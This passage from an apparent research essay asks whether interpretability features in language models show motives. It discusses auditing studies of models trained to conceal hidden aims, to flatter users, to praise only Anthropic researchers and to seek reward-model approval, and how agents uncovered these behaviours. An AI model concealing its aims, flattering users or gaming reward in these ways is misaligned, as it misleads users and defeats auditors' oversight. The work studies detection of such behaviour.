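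Before this training, however, the same feature in Llama was active mainly on chemistry and other technical content, including machine learning. The team don't report increasing the feature's activation or removing it, so it may only detect a bias. They are also unsure whether it would have led an auditor to discover the model's aim.

Hoffend's analysis of the same replication includes a feature closer to flattery, feature 53054, which is active on replies that deflect a question by being appreciative or validating. Hoffend ran pairs of replies, one concealing the model's aim and one confessing it, through the model at each stage of training, and compared the feature's average activation on the two kinds of reply. The difference was close to zero after training on the documents and after the exploitation training, and 0.0398 after the training in concealment.

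Compliments that help a model dodge a question could reflect a motive, but a trained habit would explain the change equally well, because the concealment training directly favoured evasive replies over confessions. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, Hoffend's earlier post, found that training had created some of the features that are more active during concealment and amplified others that were existing linguistic patterns. The amplified ones fit the register reading. Both analyses measured activity on finished replies, so they don't show that any of these features cause concealment.

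### Models with a planted habit of flattery

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the auditing game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user, "in a sensible and appropriate way". Another is deferring to users who are wrong. A third, Contextual Optimism, is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess.

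An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It reliably found the flattery through conversation alone, because the flattery appears in nearly every reply, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues explain in their summary. The agent didn't need interpretability tools, so the result provides no evidence about whether a flattery feature would have revealed the behaviour. The team don't report which features were active in the flattering models, and they didn't remove any features to see whether the flattery stopped.

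Across all behaviours, autoencoders provided little benefit. Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model complete many varied pieces of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The autoencoder did help in one case, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 because features for AI governance suggested a subject to ask about.

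None of the interpretability tools helped with Contextual Optimism. The autoencoder tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 generic prompts, which would be unlikely to activate a feature for praising Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's side of many conversations did work. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the four models with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

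Training a model on examples of selective praise is enough to make it praise only Anthropic employees, even if it doesn't represent what Anthropic could do for it. An observer might well conclude that the model was currying favour, but selective flattery can also be a learned habit that depends on who is being praised. One test would be whether the flattery changes after the model learns that Anthropic researchers mark down praise. It should change if it is a strategy for winning their approval and continue if it is a habit.

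These models would therefore make good controls for a test of motives. A test that found a motive in the model trained by example to flatter everyone would probably be too easy to pass. The benchmark also shows how easily an investigator can misinterpret a behaviour. One planted behaviour is to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and agents that read accurate summaries of it mistook it for sycophancy.

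### Whether a broad cause of flattery is already a motive

Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, offers the best reply to the objection that this evidence could never reveal a motive because a feature is only a cause. A courtier's motive for flattering the king is a state that leads him to flatter at dinner, in council and in his letters. If a state in a language model leads to flattery across an equally wide range of contexts, that may be all a motive is, since we require nothing more of the courtier.

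The reply is right that a motive doesn't need anything hidden beyond its effects, but a wide range of effects isn't enough. A person's native accent affects everything they say, and nobody calls it a motive. An actor who puts on an accent to get parts does have a motive, and will switch to another accent when a director wants one. The native accent and the actor's motive therefore differ in what they do. Similarly, the courtier's motive leads him to flatter, but it would also lead him to speak bluntly to a king who despised flatterers.

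Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes a similar distinction for emotions. Steering experiments like those on Claude's emotion vectors show that a representation affects behaviour, but not that it coordinates attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion does in a person. Zare also grants that steering might work because the model uses such representations to predict human text. On Zare's account, a disposition counts as something like a value only if it persists through superficial changes and without immediate approval. If a model has a motive to win approval, its pursuit of approval should persist, but it should stop flattering when flattery no longer helps it win approval.

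By this standard, the bias features in the audited model come closer to a functional motive than the praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same group of features contributed to an extra verse in a poem, a reminder to vote, advice to call the emergency services and an odd soup recipe. These behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly rate them highly. In contrast, clamping the praise feature has produced only lavish praise and acceptance of a false claim that invited praise.

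The documents had listed all four behaviours in advance, so a state that represents "things on the list" would explain them as well as one that represents "whatever reward models like". Only the test with new preferences distinguishes the two, and Anthropic has not reported suppressing the features during that test. If suppression removed the model's extra compliance with reward models but left its compliance with mathematicians unchanged, the features would be functioning as a motive.

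If the assistant adapts its behaviour to whatever earns reward, that aim predicts its replies to users just as well even if, as a sceptic could say, the model is only playing a character who wants reward. The features were almost never active outside conversations, which supports the sceptic's description and limits the claim to the assistant.

The same kind of experiment could test a flattery feature. Suppose two users share the same mediocre poem with the model. One enjoys compliments, and the other has said they respect only harsh critics. An experimenter could raise the feature moderately while the model replies to each user. If the feature represents a flattering style, both users should receive more praise. If it represents seeking the user's approval, the reply to the second user should become harsher.
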